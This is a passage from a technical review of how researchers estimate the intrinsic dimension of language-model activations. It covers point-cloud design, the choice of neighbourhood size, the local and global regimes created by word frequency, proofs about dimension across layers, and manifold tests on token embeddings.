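The first way is to take one activation from each of many texts, usually the last token's. In a model that reads from left to right, an activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so only the last one can reflect the whole text. The dimension of this set of activations describes how the model spreads different texts apart at one layer. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* uses 10,000 random 20-word passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, and treats the result as a property of the layer rather than of any one text. Yin and colleagues use the last-token activations of 2,000 answers that a model wrote to questions from one dataset to estimate how complicated the region around a single answer is.

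The second way is to take all the tokens of one prompt, as *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues, 2025) does. Each prompt then has its own point cloud and its own dimension at each layer, which describes how varied its tokens are in context. This suits tasks such as sorting prompts into harmless and harmful ones. But the cloud can't have more points than the prompt has tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues consider about 500 tokens the minimum for a reliable estimate, and in their main analysis they cut every prompt to 1,024 tokens so that differences in length could not affect the result.

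The third way is to pool tokens from a whole dataset, as *Less is More* does. The estimate around a token then describes how tokens with similar activations vary across many texts. Pooling makes it easy to collect many points, but a sample of 60,000 tokens from 7,000 texts has about nine tokens per text on average. Tokens from the same text share much of their context, so they violate the estimators' assumption that points are drawn independently.

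Viswanathan and colleagues show how much the choice of activations matters by shuffling the order of tokens. When they used the activations of all tokens in a single prompt, shuffling raised the peak that dimension reached across layers. They also took a 20-token stretch from each of 2,244 prompts and kept only the last token's activation. Shuffling these stretches lowered the peak, as Emily Cheng and colleagues had found in an earlier study of last tokens. Typical dimensions were around 10 for single prompts and 40 for last tokens.

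Viswanathan and colleagues' explanation is less convincing than the measurements. They argue that last tokens from different prompts have little meaning in common, which inflates the dimension, but also that shuffled last tokens have even less in common, which lowers it. Whatever the reason, saying that disordered text has a higher or lower dimension makes no sense without specifying the point cloud.

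### Settings of the main studies

In the table, N is the number of activations in one cloud. For GRIDE, k is the rank of the farther of the two neighbours.

| Study | Models | Point cloud | Layer | N | k | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Llama-2, 7B and 13B | Last token of each answer | One middle layer | 2,000 | 500 | MLE and GeoMLE |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Four language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters | All tokens of one prompt | Every layer | 1,024 | 4 | GRIDE |
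| *Less is More* | RoBERTa, BERT, GPT-2 and a tiny model trained on arithmetic | Tokens pooled from a dataset | Mainly the last | 60,000 (up to 3,000 for arithmetic) | 2, within regions of 128 tokens (64 for arithmetic) | Localised TwoNN |
| Yu and colleagues | Vision models | One vector per image | Image embedding | Thousands | 100, then a range; 50 or 1,000 across architectures | MLE |
| *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* | OPT and Pythia (language), WavLM and Whisper (speech) | Last token of each passage or audio clip | Every layer | 10,000 | See its Appendix C | GRIDE |
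| Osman and colleagues | Eight language models | Last token of each passage, always a chosen word | Every layer | 10,000 | 16 to 512 | GRIDE, with MLE as a check |

No two rows match closely enough to compare the values of their dimensions. The last two are the closest match, since both use GRIDE on 10,000 last tokens at every layer and include the 410-million and 6.9-billion-parameter versions of Pythia. The shapes of their curves across layers can therefore be compared at equal k. But their passages differ in length, and only Osman and colleagues control which word comes last.

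Yin and colleagues also use last tokens, but each neighbourhood contains a quarter of the points in the cloud, compared with at most 5 per cent for Osman and colleagues. When they follow a model through further training, they use 500 neighbours out of 1,000 points. Their estimates are local only in the sense that each is for one answer. Viswanathan and colleagues and *Less is More* both include tokens from the middle of texts, but Viswanathan and colleagues take all of a token's neighbours from the same text. The vision study is closest to the last-token design, but uses images instead of texts.

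The studies also choose layers differently. Yin and colleagues add up the estimates for all answers at each layer and use the layer after the one with the largest total. The rule needs no labels, but they arrived at it by seeing where detection worked best on labelled answers. Reporting every layer avoids the choice but leaves readers to pick the best from dozens of results.

The choice of k can cause the same problem. Yu and colleagues compared correlations across many values of k, then used the values that gave the largest correlations in their analysis across architectures (k = 50 for similarity between models and k = 1,000 for similarity to the brain). Choosing k this way tends to exaggerate the correlation. An estimate based on 1,000 neighbours is also barely local.

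Viswanathan and colleagues chose k by plotting the estimate for one prompt as the farther neighbour's rank increased from 2 to 256, and settled on 4. They also tested how far the density around a token stays roughly constant, which the estimators require, and found that it does so out to about the 20th neighbour, well past the fourth.

A further check of theirs was inconclusive. The ratios of second to first neighbour distances followed the straight line that TwoNN requires, but the ratios of fourth to second did not. They say that this case needs a more sophisticated test. In fact, GRIDE's own assumptions predict a curve here. Three points lie inside the ball that reaches to the fourth neighbour, and the ratio q exceeds s when at least two of them lie within 1/s of the radius. With u = s^(−d), this gives

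P(q > s) = 3u² − 2u³

The observed ratios should be compared with this curve. Failing to follow a straight line doesn't count against the estimate.

### Why short distances are hard to reach

The obvious way to make an estimate more local is to use closer neighbours, but in high dimensions this barely changes the distance. In a sample of N points, a ball of radius r holds about N·c·r^d of them. Setting this number equal to k and solving for r gives the typical distance to the k-th neighbour:

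r_k ≈ (k / (c·N))^(1/d)

Halving the distance at fixed k therefore takes 2^d times as many points. That is 4 times as many in two dimensions, 1,024 times in ten and about a million times in twenty.

Lowering k also does little to shrink the neighbourhood. Osman and colleagues vary k from 16 to 512, a factor of 32. In a smooth ten-dimensional cloud, the 512th neighbour would be only 1.41 times as far away as the 16th, and in forty dimensions only 1.09 times. For a point at the centre of a uniform ten-dimensional ball of 10,000 points, even the 16th neighbour lies at 53 per cent of the ball's radius. With 2,000 points and k = 500, as in the study of answers, the 500th neighbour lies at 87 per cent. The ball would have to contain 160 billion points to bring the 16th neighbour within a tenth of the radius.

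Such samples would take too long to process. *Less is More* reports a running time of about 20 minutes on a two-core machine for tens of thousands of points, and the time for an exact neighbour search grows with the square of N. A thousand times as many points would therefore take about a million times as long, or roughly 38 years.

The formula also shows a limit of stability tests. *Less is More* increased N from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, found that the mean estimate soon settled, and chose 60,000. But the estimates were around 7, and in seven dimensions ten times as many points shorten the distances between neighbours by only 28 per cent. The test therefore shows that 60,000 tokens are enough for a repeatable estimate, but not that the estimate would stay the same at much shorter distances.

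Yu and colleagues varied the width of the point cloud while keeping the number of points fixed. For each vision model, they picked one image at random and ran the estimator on its 1,000 nearest neighbours, then on 1,000 images drawn from the whole dataset. The first cloud is narrower than the second, but both have the same number of points, so a difference between the estimates can't come from sample size. However, they tested the neighbourhood of only one image per model, and other images might give different results.

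Yin and colleagues' estimates ranged from 6 to 30 and fell both as k increased and as the dataset grew. If only the distance r_k mattered, a larger dataset should have raised them. This is because r_k depends only on k/N, so increasing N would have the same effect as reducing k. The larger datasets may have lowered the estimates because they contain more answers that end in the same token. If such endings have similar activations, the added points form tight clusters rather than filling the cloud evenly.

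### An experiment on lexical diversity

Osman and colleagues tested directly how such clusters affect the estimates. They split WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, into about 84 million passages of four sentences. They cut each passage off after a randomly chosen word in the fourth sentence, so that the model had three full sentences of context, and kept only the passages that ended in nouns. To limit labelling errors, they counted a word as a noun only if it occurred at least 300 times and an automatic tagger labelled it a noun in at least 80 per cent of those occurrences.

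Osman and colleagues built eleven datasets of 10,000 samples each from these passages. The number of different nouns was 1, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000, 1,250, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000, and every noun in a dataset had the same number of samples, so the datasets ranged from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 nouns in one context each. The preceding sentences varied freely in every dataset, so only the diversity of the last word differed by design. They drew four versions of each dataset, with the same nouns in different passages, and the estimates hardly varied between versions.

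They ran GRIDE at every layer of Qwen3-8B for k = 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, comparing the distance to the k-th neighbour with the distance to the (k/2)-th. At every k, the datasets split into a low-dimension group with few nouns and a high-dimension group with many. Dimension fell as the number of nouns increased in the first group, but rose up to a ceiling in the second. One dataset lay between the groups at each k, and at larger k it was one with fewer nouns.

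### Deriving the transition

The explanation rests on the assumption that activations of the same word in different contexts lie closer to each other than to activations of other words. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh found evidence for this in older language models. Suppose a sample of N activations contains n different words, each appearing m = N/n times. Each activation then has m − 1 others of the same word, which by assumption are its nearest neighbours, so its m-th neighbour must come from a different word.

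Since GRIDE uses two neighbours, there are three cases:

- If k < m, both neighbours are the same word as the starting point. The estimate describes how one word's activation varies with context. Osman and colleagues call this the local regime.
- If k/2 ≥ m, both neighbours are other words. The estimate describes how different words are arranged, which is the global regime.
- If k/2 < m ≤ k, the closer neighbour is the same word and the farther one is not. The estimate mixes the two.

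The mixture begins at m = k, which means at n = N/k different words. The smallest possible share of other words among the k neighbours is

ρ = max(0, 1 − (m − 1)/k)

With 100 nouns in 10,000 samples, each noun has 100 samples and each activation has 99 others of its own noun. The regime then depends on k:

| k | Closer neighbour | Farther neighbour | Regime | Smallest share of other nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
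| 64 | 32nd, same noun | 64th, same noun | Local | 0% |
| 128 | 64th, same noun | 128th, other noun | Mixed | 23% |
| 256 | 128th, other noun | 256th, other noun | Global | 61% |

By the same arithmetic, each k in the experiment has exactly one mixed dataset, ranging from 1,000 nouns at k = 16 to 25 nouns at k = 512. This matches the plots, each of which had one dataset between the two groups.

The rule also explains the reversal between nouns and prepositions, which Osman and colleagues measured at k = 128. Their first sample of 10,000 nouns contained more than 2,600 different words, or about four samples per word, so it was mostly in the global regime. The 10,000 prepositions came from about 43 words, or more than 230 samples per word on average, and were mostly in the local regime. The first comparison was therefore between the arrangement of many different nouns and the variation of a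 few prepositions across contexts. For the second comparison, Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class with 400 samples per word, which puts both classes in the local regime. Prepositions had the higher dimension in this comparison, which means that a typical preposition varies more with context than a typical noun. The result does not show which class has the higher dimension in the global regime. Testing that with 25 words at k = 128 would require at most 64 samples per word.

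### How well the rule holds

If the counting argument is right, the transition should depend only on k/m. Osman and colleagues plotted the estimates against this ratio at four layers of Qwen3-8B. The curves for all six values of k coincided and rose through the predicted point, k/m = 1, though they were somewhat noisier at the last layer. The rule has no adjustable parameters, so a fit across a 32-fold range of k is strong evidence for it.

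The transition also appeared at the predicted place in the seven other models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. It appeared as well in datasets that mixed nouns with verbs, adjectives, adverbs and proper nouns, and when the MLE replaced GRIDE on Qwen3-8B. But the MLE behaves differently past the transition because it uses every distance out to the k-th neighbour. If any word occurs more than once, some of those distances are between activations of the same word, so the MLE never becomes purely global.

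Osman and colleagues tested the clustering assumption with the same-word fraction, the share of an activation's m − 1 nearest neighbours that belong to the same word. Perfect clustering gives 1, and no clustering gives about 1/n. With 5,000 nouns, each noun has two samples, so the fraction is how often an activation's nearest neighbour is the other sample of the same noun. The fraction stayed near 1 in early and middle layers for all datasets. It fell in later layers, most of all in the datasets with many nouns, where it ended at about 0.2 to 0.4. In the most diverse datasets, that is still roughly a thousand times the value expected without clustering, but a neighbourhood that counts as local under the rule can contain many other words in the last layers.

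This loosening explains a false peak in the late layers of the mixed datasets. Earlier studies had found that dimension peaks in the middle layers of language models, and Osman and colleagues saw this peak in both regimes, but the mixed datasets also had a second, sharper one in the late layers. In these datasets the k-th neighbour lies just outside the word's own cluster, so a small loosening of the clusters brings more words into the neighbourhood. The curve starts close to the low-dimensional group and climbs towards the high-dimensional group by the final layers. Osman and colleagues conclude that this climb is an artefact of the switch from one regime to the other, though an analyst with only one dataset and one k could mistake it for a second stage of processing.

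They are less certain why the order of the datasets differs between the regimes. For the global regime, they suggest that adding words reveals more of the directions in which words differ, until nearly all the neighbours are already other words. At k = 512, other words make up at least 99.4 per cent of the neighbours with 2,500 nouns and 99.8 per cent with 5,000, and the two curves almost coincide. For the local regime, they conjecture that adding samples of a word reveals more of the directions in which context can move it. There may be a simpler reason, because the sample size in the distance formula is m rather than N within one word's cluster, so more samples per word bring the k-th neighbour closer. Estimates in high dimensions tend to be less biased downwards at shorter distances, so the dimension would seem to rise even if the word's true dimension were the same in every dataset.

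Osman and colleagues name three limits to their findings. The texts are all from English Wikipedia, the largest model has 12 billion parameters, and they can't fully explain why clustering weakens in late layers. They also expect that properties other than the last word can create clusters. For example, texts from one technical field may lie closer together than general texts, and then nobody knows m in advance. Images of similar scenes might also cluster in vision models, but this experiment doesn't test that.

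### Ordinary text mixes the regimes

Every word in the eleven datasets had the same number of samples, whereas in ordinary text a few words are very common and most are rare. Osman and colleagues did not measure how the rule applies to ordinary text, so the following is an inference. Suppose we take 10,000 random passages, each ending at an arbitrary point. A token that ends 4 per cent of them has 400 samples. At k = 128, the neighbours of these samples all end in the same token, so the token is in the local regime. A token that ends only one passage has no neighbours with the same ending, so it is in the global regime. A token with 80 samples is in between. GRIDE combines all these tokens into a single estimate.

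The following rough estimates assume that the most common token makes up 10 per cent of the endings, the second 5 per cent, the third 3.3 per cent and so on, which is close to the usual pattern of word frequencies. At k = 128, about 26 per cent of the activations would be in the local regime, 7 per cent mixed and 67 per cent global. At k = 16, nearly half would be local. TwoNN, which corresponds to k = 2, would be local for every token with three or more samples, which make up about 64 per cent of the activations. Changing k therefore changes what the estimate describes as well as the distance at which it is taken. Changing the texts also changes what it describes, since a set of dialogues that often end in the same few words would have a larger local share than a set of encyclopaedia articles.

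This affects some comparisons more than others. *Less is More* compares a model before and after further training on the same tokens, so lexical diversity doesn't change, and only a change in how tightly the tokens cluster could shift the balance between regimes. Shuffling a prompt also keeps the count of every token, so a larger vocabulary can't explain why Viswanathan and colleagues found a higher dimension in shuffled prompts. They also replaced between 10 and 100 per cent of the words in a text with random ones, and the dimension rose with the share replaced. That result is harder to interpret, because random replacements can make the vocabulary more varied as well as making the text less coherent.

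### A checklist

1. Use the same N and k for every model, layer or group in a comparison, and choose k before looking at the outcome that the dimension is supposed to predict. If one group has more activations, draw a random subset the size of the smaller group.
2. Match lexical diversity at the measured position, with the same number of different tokens and the same number of samples for each. Two designs keep the whole cloud in one regime under GRIDE. Allowing each final token only once makes it global at any k, and ending every text with the same token makes it local at any k. In other designs, report the same-word fraction at each layer.
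3. Remove duplicate activations, padding and end-of-text markers before searching for neighbours. In a model that reads from left to right, texts that open with the same token have identical activations at that position, and a distance of zero makes the ratios infinite or undefined. Resampling with replacement also creates duplicates, so draw repeated samples without replacement.
4. Report the estimate as a curve over k, with N held fixed, and mark where k passes the number of samples per token. If a difference between two groups appears only around that point, check whether the groups are in different regimes before interpreting it.

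## Checking what the estimate measures

In most published plots of estimated intrinsic dimension against layer depth, the estimate rises in the early or middle layers and then falls. Some researchers interpret this pattern as a sign of how a model processes its input. Schulte and Rügamer argue that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise from layer to layer, and that the estimates must therefore be measuring something else.

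### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues described the hump, which researchers often call the "hunchback", in convolutional image classifiers. In 2023, Lucrezia Valeriani and colleagues extended the work to transformers, mostly those for images and protein sequences, with a preliminary look at one language model on one dataset. They found an early peak, then a valley, then less consistent signs of another peak.

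In a later, much larger study, *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) compared five language models of 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. They drew 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections, split them into batches of 10,000, and ran GRIDE on the last-token activations. In four of the models, the high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five also had another, usually smaller, peak near the end. Osman and colleagues later showed that sampling alone can produce a late peak.

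The hump also appears in smaller models. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, studied six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Each model's highest TwoNN estimate was between 19.2 and 22.1, although the ambient dimension ranged from 768 to 2,048. Small samples may explain some of this agreement, since each estimate used only about 1,800 activations. With so few points, estimators tend to underestimate high dimensions more than low ones, which pushes the estimates closer together.

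### Reading the peak as abstraction

Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first forms an abstract representation of a text's syntax and meaning. Part of their evidence is that the peak depends on learned structure. When they shuffled the words of each text collection, the estimates stayed low at every layer. Across copies of Pythia saved at successive points in training, the estimates rose and the peak sharpened.

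Shuffled and intact text share the same vocabulary, but their dimensions were often estimated with different GRIDE neighbour ranks. Cheng and colleagues chose the ranks by eye for each combination of model and text collection, looking for a range where the estimate levelled off. In 12 of the 15 combinations, they chose different ranks for intact and shuffled text, sometimes by a factor of four. Halving or doubling the ranks changed their main curves very little, so the choice of ranks probably doesn't explain the whole gap between intact and shuffled text, but using the same ranks for both would have ruled this out.

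The study also used small classifiers, called probes, to recover information about a sentence from the activations at each layer. Probes for superficial properties, such as sentence length, became less accurate during the peak. Other probes had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, whether a random word had replaced a noun or verb, or whether two clauses were in the wrong order. Their accuracy came close to its maximum during the peak and then mostly stayed there. Simple classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments showed the same pattern. OPT is the most informative case because its peak and its changes in probe accuracy both come later. This makes it less likely that the two coincide only because each happens at a certain depth, although OPT is only one model.

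Cheng and colleagues also compared which texts are neighbours at different layers. They took each text's nearest neighbour at one layer and found its rank among the text's neighbours at another, then scaled the average rank so that 0 means the neighbours carry over and 1 means they are unrelated. Texts that were neighbours at the peak were often far apart at the first layer. The peak layers of different models had similar neighbours, although some layers outside the peaks matched as well. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (Cheng and Antonello, 2024) reports that the layer profile also corresponds to how well each layer predicts brain activity.

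Models with an earlier peak were better at predicting the next token. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, the rank correlation between the start of the peak and average surprisal was 0.65 (p = 0.01). A higher peak also went with lower surprisal, but more weakly (−0.46, p = 0.09). The 15 combinations come from only five models, so they aren't independent and both p-values are probably too small.

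Valeriani and colleagues had reached a conflicting interpretation. They found that information about meaning came together in the low-dimensional valley after the first peak. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the methods may explain the difference, since the earlier study averaged each sequence's activations and looked for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Neither study tested whether changing a layer's dimension alters the model's processing, which Cheng and colleagues propose as future work.

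### Why the true dimension cannot rise

Both interpretations assume that the estimates follow the intrinsic dimension at least roughly, so that a higher estimate means a higher dimension. Schulte and Rügamer reject this assumption with a short proof about pointwise dimension:

1. A map f is called Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that f never moves two points more than L times as far apart as they were.
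2. Almost all the components of neural networks are Lipschitz, including linear and convolutional layers, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions. A chain of Lipschitz maps is Lipschitz too.
3. Take a ball of radius ρ around a point x. After the layer, everything in that ball lies within Lρ of f(x). If μ is the distribution before the layer and ν the distribution after it, then ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) ≥ μ(B(x, ρ)).
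4. Take logarithms and divide by log(Lρ), which is negative for small ρ and so reverses the inequality:

log ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / log(Lρ) ≤ log μ(B(x, ρ)) / (log ρ + log L)

5. As ρ goes to zero, log L becomes negligible beside log ρ. The left side becomes the pointwise dimension after the layer, and the right side becomes the one before it.

A layer can therefore lower a cloud's dimension by flattening it, but it can't raise the dimension. Underestimation doesn't explain why the estimates rise across layers, because an estimator that always returned half the true dimension would still give estimates that stayed level or fell. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that even the relative pattern across layers doesn't indicate the true dimension.

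The proof also covers data on several disconnected manifolds, because it applies at each point separately. Schulte and Rügamer checked this case by estimating dimensions for one image category at a time in several convolutional networks, and the estimates still rose.

In an appendix, Schulte and Rügamer note that standard self-attention, the operation through which a transformer passes information between tokens, is not Lipschitz if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. It is Lipschitz on any closed and bounded set, so the theorem holds when inputs are restricted to such a set. This condition is mild for current language models, which usually limit the size of activations by normalising them before attention. The appendix also lists discontinuous operations, such as top-k gating, which mixture-of-experts models use to send each token to a few of their subnetworks.

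The theorem has a more serious gap when the point cloud contains only last-token activations. It relates a layer's whole input to its whole output, but the last token's activation depends on the previous layer's activations for all the tokens in the text. Suppose every text has 20 tokens and ends in "the". Before the first layer, all the last-token vectors are identical, so their cloud is a single point with dimension zero. After attention, they differ according to context. If the earlier words could vary continuously, the true dimension of the last-token cloud would rise. The theorem limits that dimension only by the dimension of the input vectors for all 20 tokens taken together, which could be much higher. The theorem therefore applies directly to convolutional networks, where the cloud contains a layer's whole output, but not to the last-token profiles of language models.

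### Why text has dimension zero

A different argument from Schulte and Rügamer does cover last tokens. A language model has a finite vocabulary and every prompt has a finite length, so the set of all possible prompts is countable, meaning they could be written in one numbered list. The activations they produce at any layer also form a countable set, and every countable set has a Hausdorff dimension of zero.

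The pointwise dimension is also zero. If an activation occurs with probability c, every ball of radius r around it has probability at least c, and log c / log r goes to zero as r shrinks. This argument doesn't require the layers to be Lipschitz, so neither the condition on attention nor the gap for last tokens affects it.

So for text, even the distribution behind the data has dimension zero. Schulte and Rügamer don't extend this conclusion to images. They regard the discreteness of stored images as a technical approximation, because one image can change smoothly into another, while no token lies halfway between two others.

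The dimension is indeed zero in the limit of zero radius, but this has little bearing on the estimates, and for text that limit is the wrong thing to estimate. By the same reasoning, a sheet of paper has dimension zero because it consists of finitely many atoms. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens, and even if most are nonsense, a sample of 10,000 passages is too small to reveal the gaps between the rest. A true dimension of zero at every layer also can't explain why the estimates rise and fall.

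### What drives the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause of the hump in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They ran GRIDE at six scales, from the first and second neighbours to the 32nd and 64th, and plotted the neighbour distances used in the estimates. Distances to near and far neighbours both grew with depth. In the early layers, they grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimates. In later layers, the farther distances grew slightly faster and the estimates fell a little.

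The MLE changes when neighbour distances all grow by a similar amount, but not when they all grow by the same factor. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours lie at distances 10 and 11. The MLE with k = 2 gives 1 / ln(11/10), or 10.5. Adding 10 to both distances gives 20 and 21, and the estimate rises to 20.5. Doubling them gives 20 and 22, and the estimate stays at 10.5.

The activation vectors grew longer across layers in much the same way as the neighbour distances grew. Schulte and Rügamer think this expansion very likely drives the growth in distances. They suggest that a model adds information about each text's context to its last token, which moves different texts into different regions. But uniform expansion can't produce the hump in the estimates, because enlarging the whole cloud by one factor leaves every ratio of distances unchanged, so the cloud must expand more in some directions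 than in others. In their convolutional networks, the estimates also rise and fall, even though the vectors tend to get shorter with depth.

They rule out two other explanations. The ambient dimension is 4,096 at every layer of the three language models, so it can't cause a change between layers. The average cosine similarity, which measures the angle between pairs of activations, also stays nearly constant across layers, at around 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. Viswanathan and colleagues found rising cosine similarity in Llama, but they compared tokens from the same prompt.

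The result on average cosine similarity mostly reflects distant pairs, because most pairs in a cloud are far apart, whereas the estimators use only neighbours. Multiplying every vector by the same factor would leave both the angles and the estimates unchanged. So when the estimates rise or fall, either the angles between neighbours or the relative lengths of the vectors must be changing, even if the average angle isn't.

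Von Neumann entropy, a global measure, matched the GRIDE estimates most closely. It rose in the early layers and fell in later ones, much like the estimates, and the vision models showed a similar match. Lipschitz layers can raise entropy. For example, a strip of paper 1 metre long and 1 millimetre wide looks one-dimensional at a scale of centimetres, and nearly all its variance lies along its length. A layer that stretched the width a thousandfold would turn the strip into a square. Both the entropy and the estimate at that scale would rise, although the strip was already two-dimensional. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest reading the estimates as a reflection of how variance is distributed, rather than as intrinsic dimensions.

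Their evidence for this reading is that the curves have similar shapes, but any two measures that rise once and fall once will look alike when plotted against depth. The match doesn't show that the measures agree across models or types of text. A more direct check would be to generate an artificial cloud for each layer from a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix as the real activations, then run the same estimator on it with the same N and k. The artificial cloud would have the same variance in every linear direction but no clusters or curved surfaces. If the two estimates agreed, the covariance would be enough to explain the real estimate. If they differed clearly, the neighbour distances would contain information that entropy misses.

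### A folded curve

The theorem describes the limit as the radius goes to zero, but estimators work at finite distances, where log L in step 4 is not negligible. Suppose L is 10 and a ball of radius ρ holds a share ρ^d of the mass. At ρ = 0.01, log ρ is −4.6 and log L is 2.3, so the right side of the inequality equals 2d, which allows the apparent dimension to double in a single layer.

A folded curve shows how this can happen. A straight thread 12 units long, with points spread evenly along it, can be folded back and forth across a unit square in eleven parallel passes 0.1 apart. Folding never moves two points farther apart, so it is a Lipschitz map with L = 1. The thread's true dimension is 1 both before and after folding.

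When the radius of a ball around a point near the centre of the square grows from 0.02 to 0.04, the length of thread inside doubles from 0.04 to 0.08, which gives a dimension of 1. When the radius grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the length grows 4.4 times, from 1.09 to 4.79, which gives a dimension of 2.1. Before the folding, the same calculation gave 1 at both scales. A layer that folded its input like this would raise the estimate from 1 to about 2 at distances above 0.1, and the theorem would still hold.

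With 1,000 points on the folded thread, TwoNN would give about 1, because a point's nearest neighbours lie on the same pass. GRIDE with the 100th and 200th neighbours would give about 2 near the centre. Each estimate is correct at the distance it measures. Collecting more points is an easy way to reach smaller distances for a thread, but usually not for activations.

An estimate can be meaningful even if it isn't the dimension of a manifold, because it still describes how quickly the number of neighbours around an activation grows over a stated range of distances.

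Under this defence, however, an estimate of 20 no longer means that the activations lie on a 20-dimensional surface or that 20 variables would be enough to describe them. A rise between layers no longer shows that the model has added independent directions. Readers also need to know the sample size, the neighbourhood size and the choice of texts to interpret the estimate. And if the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as all the other points, a nominally local estimate is partly global, which may be one reason why it resembles entropy.

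A stable estimate over a range of k doesn't justify the stronger interpretation. Cheng and colleagues halved and doubled their typical neighbour ranks, covering the 16th to the 128th neighbour. In high dimensions these neighbours lie at nearly the same distance, so an estimate could easily stay level over that range and still change at much shorter distances.

The defence also affects Schulte and Rügamer's proposed standard for future estimators, that estimates should not increase across Lipschitz layers. The standard makes sense for an estimator that aims at the limit of zero radius, but an estimator that correctly measured the folded thread at distances above 0.1 would fail it.

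Schulte and Rügamer accept the measured curves and dispute only what they represent, so their objection doesn't affect most of Cheng and colleagues' evidence. The peak may still mark the layers where information about syntax and meaning becomes easy to extract. But entropy might mark the same layers, in which case the local estimate would add nothing to the interpretation.

### Testing for a manifold directly

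TwoNN and GRIDE return a number for almost any set of points, whether or not the points lie on a manifold, so a low estimate can't confirm the manifold hypothesis. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) presents a test that can reject the hypothesis and applies it to token embeddings, the vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary items and passes to its first layer. It tests GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics.

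For each token, the test counts how many other tokens lie within a radius r and plots the logarithm of the count against log r. On a manifold that doesn't bend too sharply, the plot should be a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Robinson and colleagues also test for a looser structure, the fibre bundle, which can look like a thick rope. When r is small, increasing it takes in more of the rope in every direction, but when r is larger, increasing it takes in more only along the rope's length. The slope may fall as r grows, but it should not rise. Any significant change in slope is evidence against a manifold, and a significant rise is also evidence against a fibre bundle.

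The table gives the number of tokens at which the test rejected each structure, and the median dimension at smaller and larger radii:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Manifold rejected | Fibre bundle rejected (smaller / larger radii) | Median dimension (smaller / larger radii) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 / 7 | 389 / 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 / 1 | 4,096 / 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 / 2 | 48 / 6 |
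| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 / 0 | 108 / 5 |

The test rejects a gently curved manifold at only about one token in a thousand, but one valid rejection is enough to show that the embeddings as a whole don't form one. The other tokens aren't evidence for a manifold, because the test can't confirm that structure. The medians matter more for estimating dimension. In GPT-2, the median dimension around a token falls from 389 to 14 when the radius grows, so no single dimension describes these embeddings.

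This test is valid only at radii below the manifold's reach, a distance that is small when a surface bends sharply or passes close to itself. The folded thread is a manifold if its turns are smooth, yet its slope rises from 1 to about 2 once the ball reaches the neighbouring passes. Its reach is at most 0.05. Robinson and colleagues chose the maximum radius by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that if the true reach is smaller than this radius, a rejection may reflect strong curvature rather than a break in the manifold.

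Robinson and colleagues measured only the input embeddings. They prove that irregularities in these embeddings can persist into the output of almost any transformer if the embeddings' dimension is low enough relative to the ambient dimension and the context is long enough. Mistral and Pythia meet these conditions when the median dimensions at smaller radii are used, but GPT-2 and Llemma don't. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts with irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work. Mabrok argues that later layers arrange activations on a smooth manifold even if the embeddings don't lie on one. His evidence is low dimension estimates and low measured curvature, but neither tests the manifold hypothesis as Robinson and colleagues did for embeddings.

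## Designing a test of what local dimension predicts

Claims that dimension predicts something usually rest on a correlation between dimension estimates and an outcome, such as accuracy or similarity to another model. The conclusions this correlation can support depend on which cases it includes, which other predictors the estimates are compared with, and how much freedom the analyst had in choosing settings. The examples below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

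### What counts as a case

A case can be a model, a layer, a checkpoint (a copy of a model saved during training) or a single input. The direction of a correlation can change from one kind of case to another. In this invented example, each cell gives the local dimension of a layer and a score, which might be how well the layer's activations predict brain activity:

| Model | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
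|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, score 0.60 | 12, score 0.65 | 14, score 0.70 |
| B | 20, score 0.40 | 22, score 0.45 | 24, score 0.50 |
| C | 30, score 0.20 | 32, score 0.25 | 34, score 0.30 |

The correlation between dimension and score is +1 across the layers of each model, but −1 across the models at any one depth. Pooling all nine model-layer pairs gives −0.90, because the models differ from each other more than their layers do. To get the highest score, one should therefore pick the model with the lowest dimension, then the layer of that model with the highest. The claim that dimension predicts the score is true in both cases, but it is useful as advice only if it specifies whether layers or models are being compared.

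A study that measures several layers in each of several models can separate how dimension relates to score across layers within a model from how it relates across models. Subtracting each model's average dimension and average score from its layers' values leaves the variation between layers, and the averages themselves give the variation between models. The correlation between dimension and score should be computed separately for the subtracted values and for the averages.

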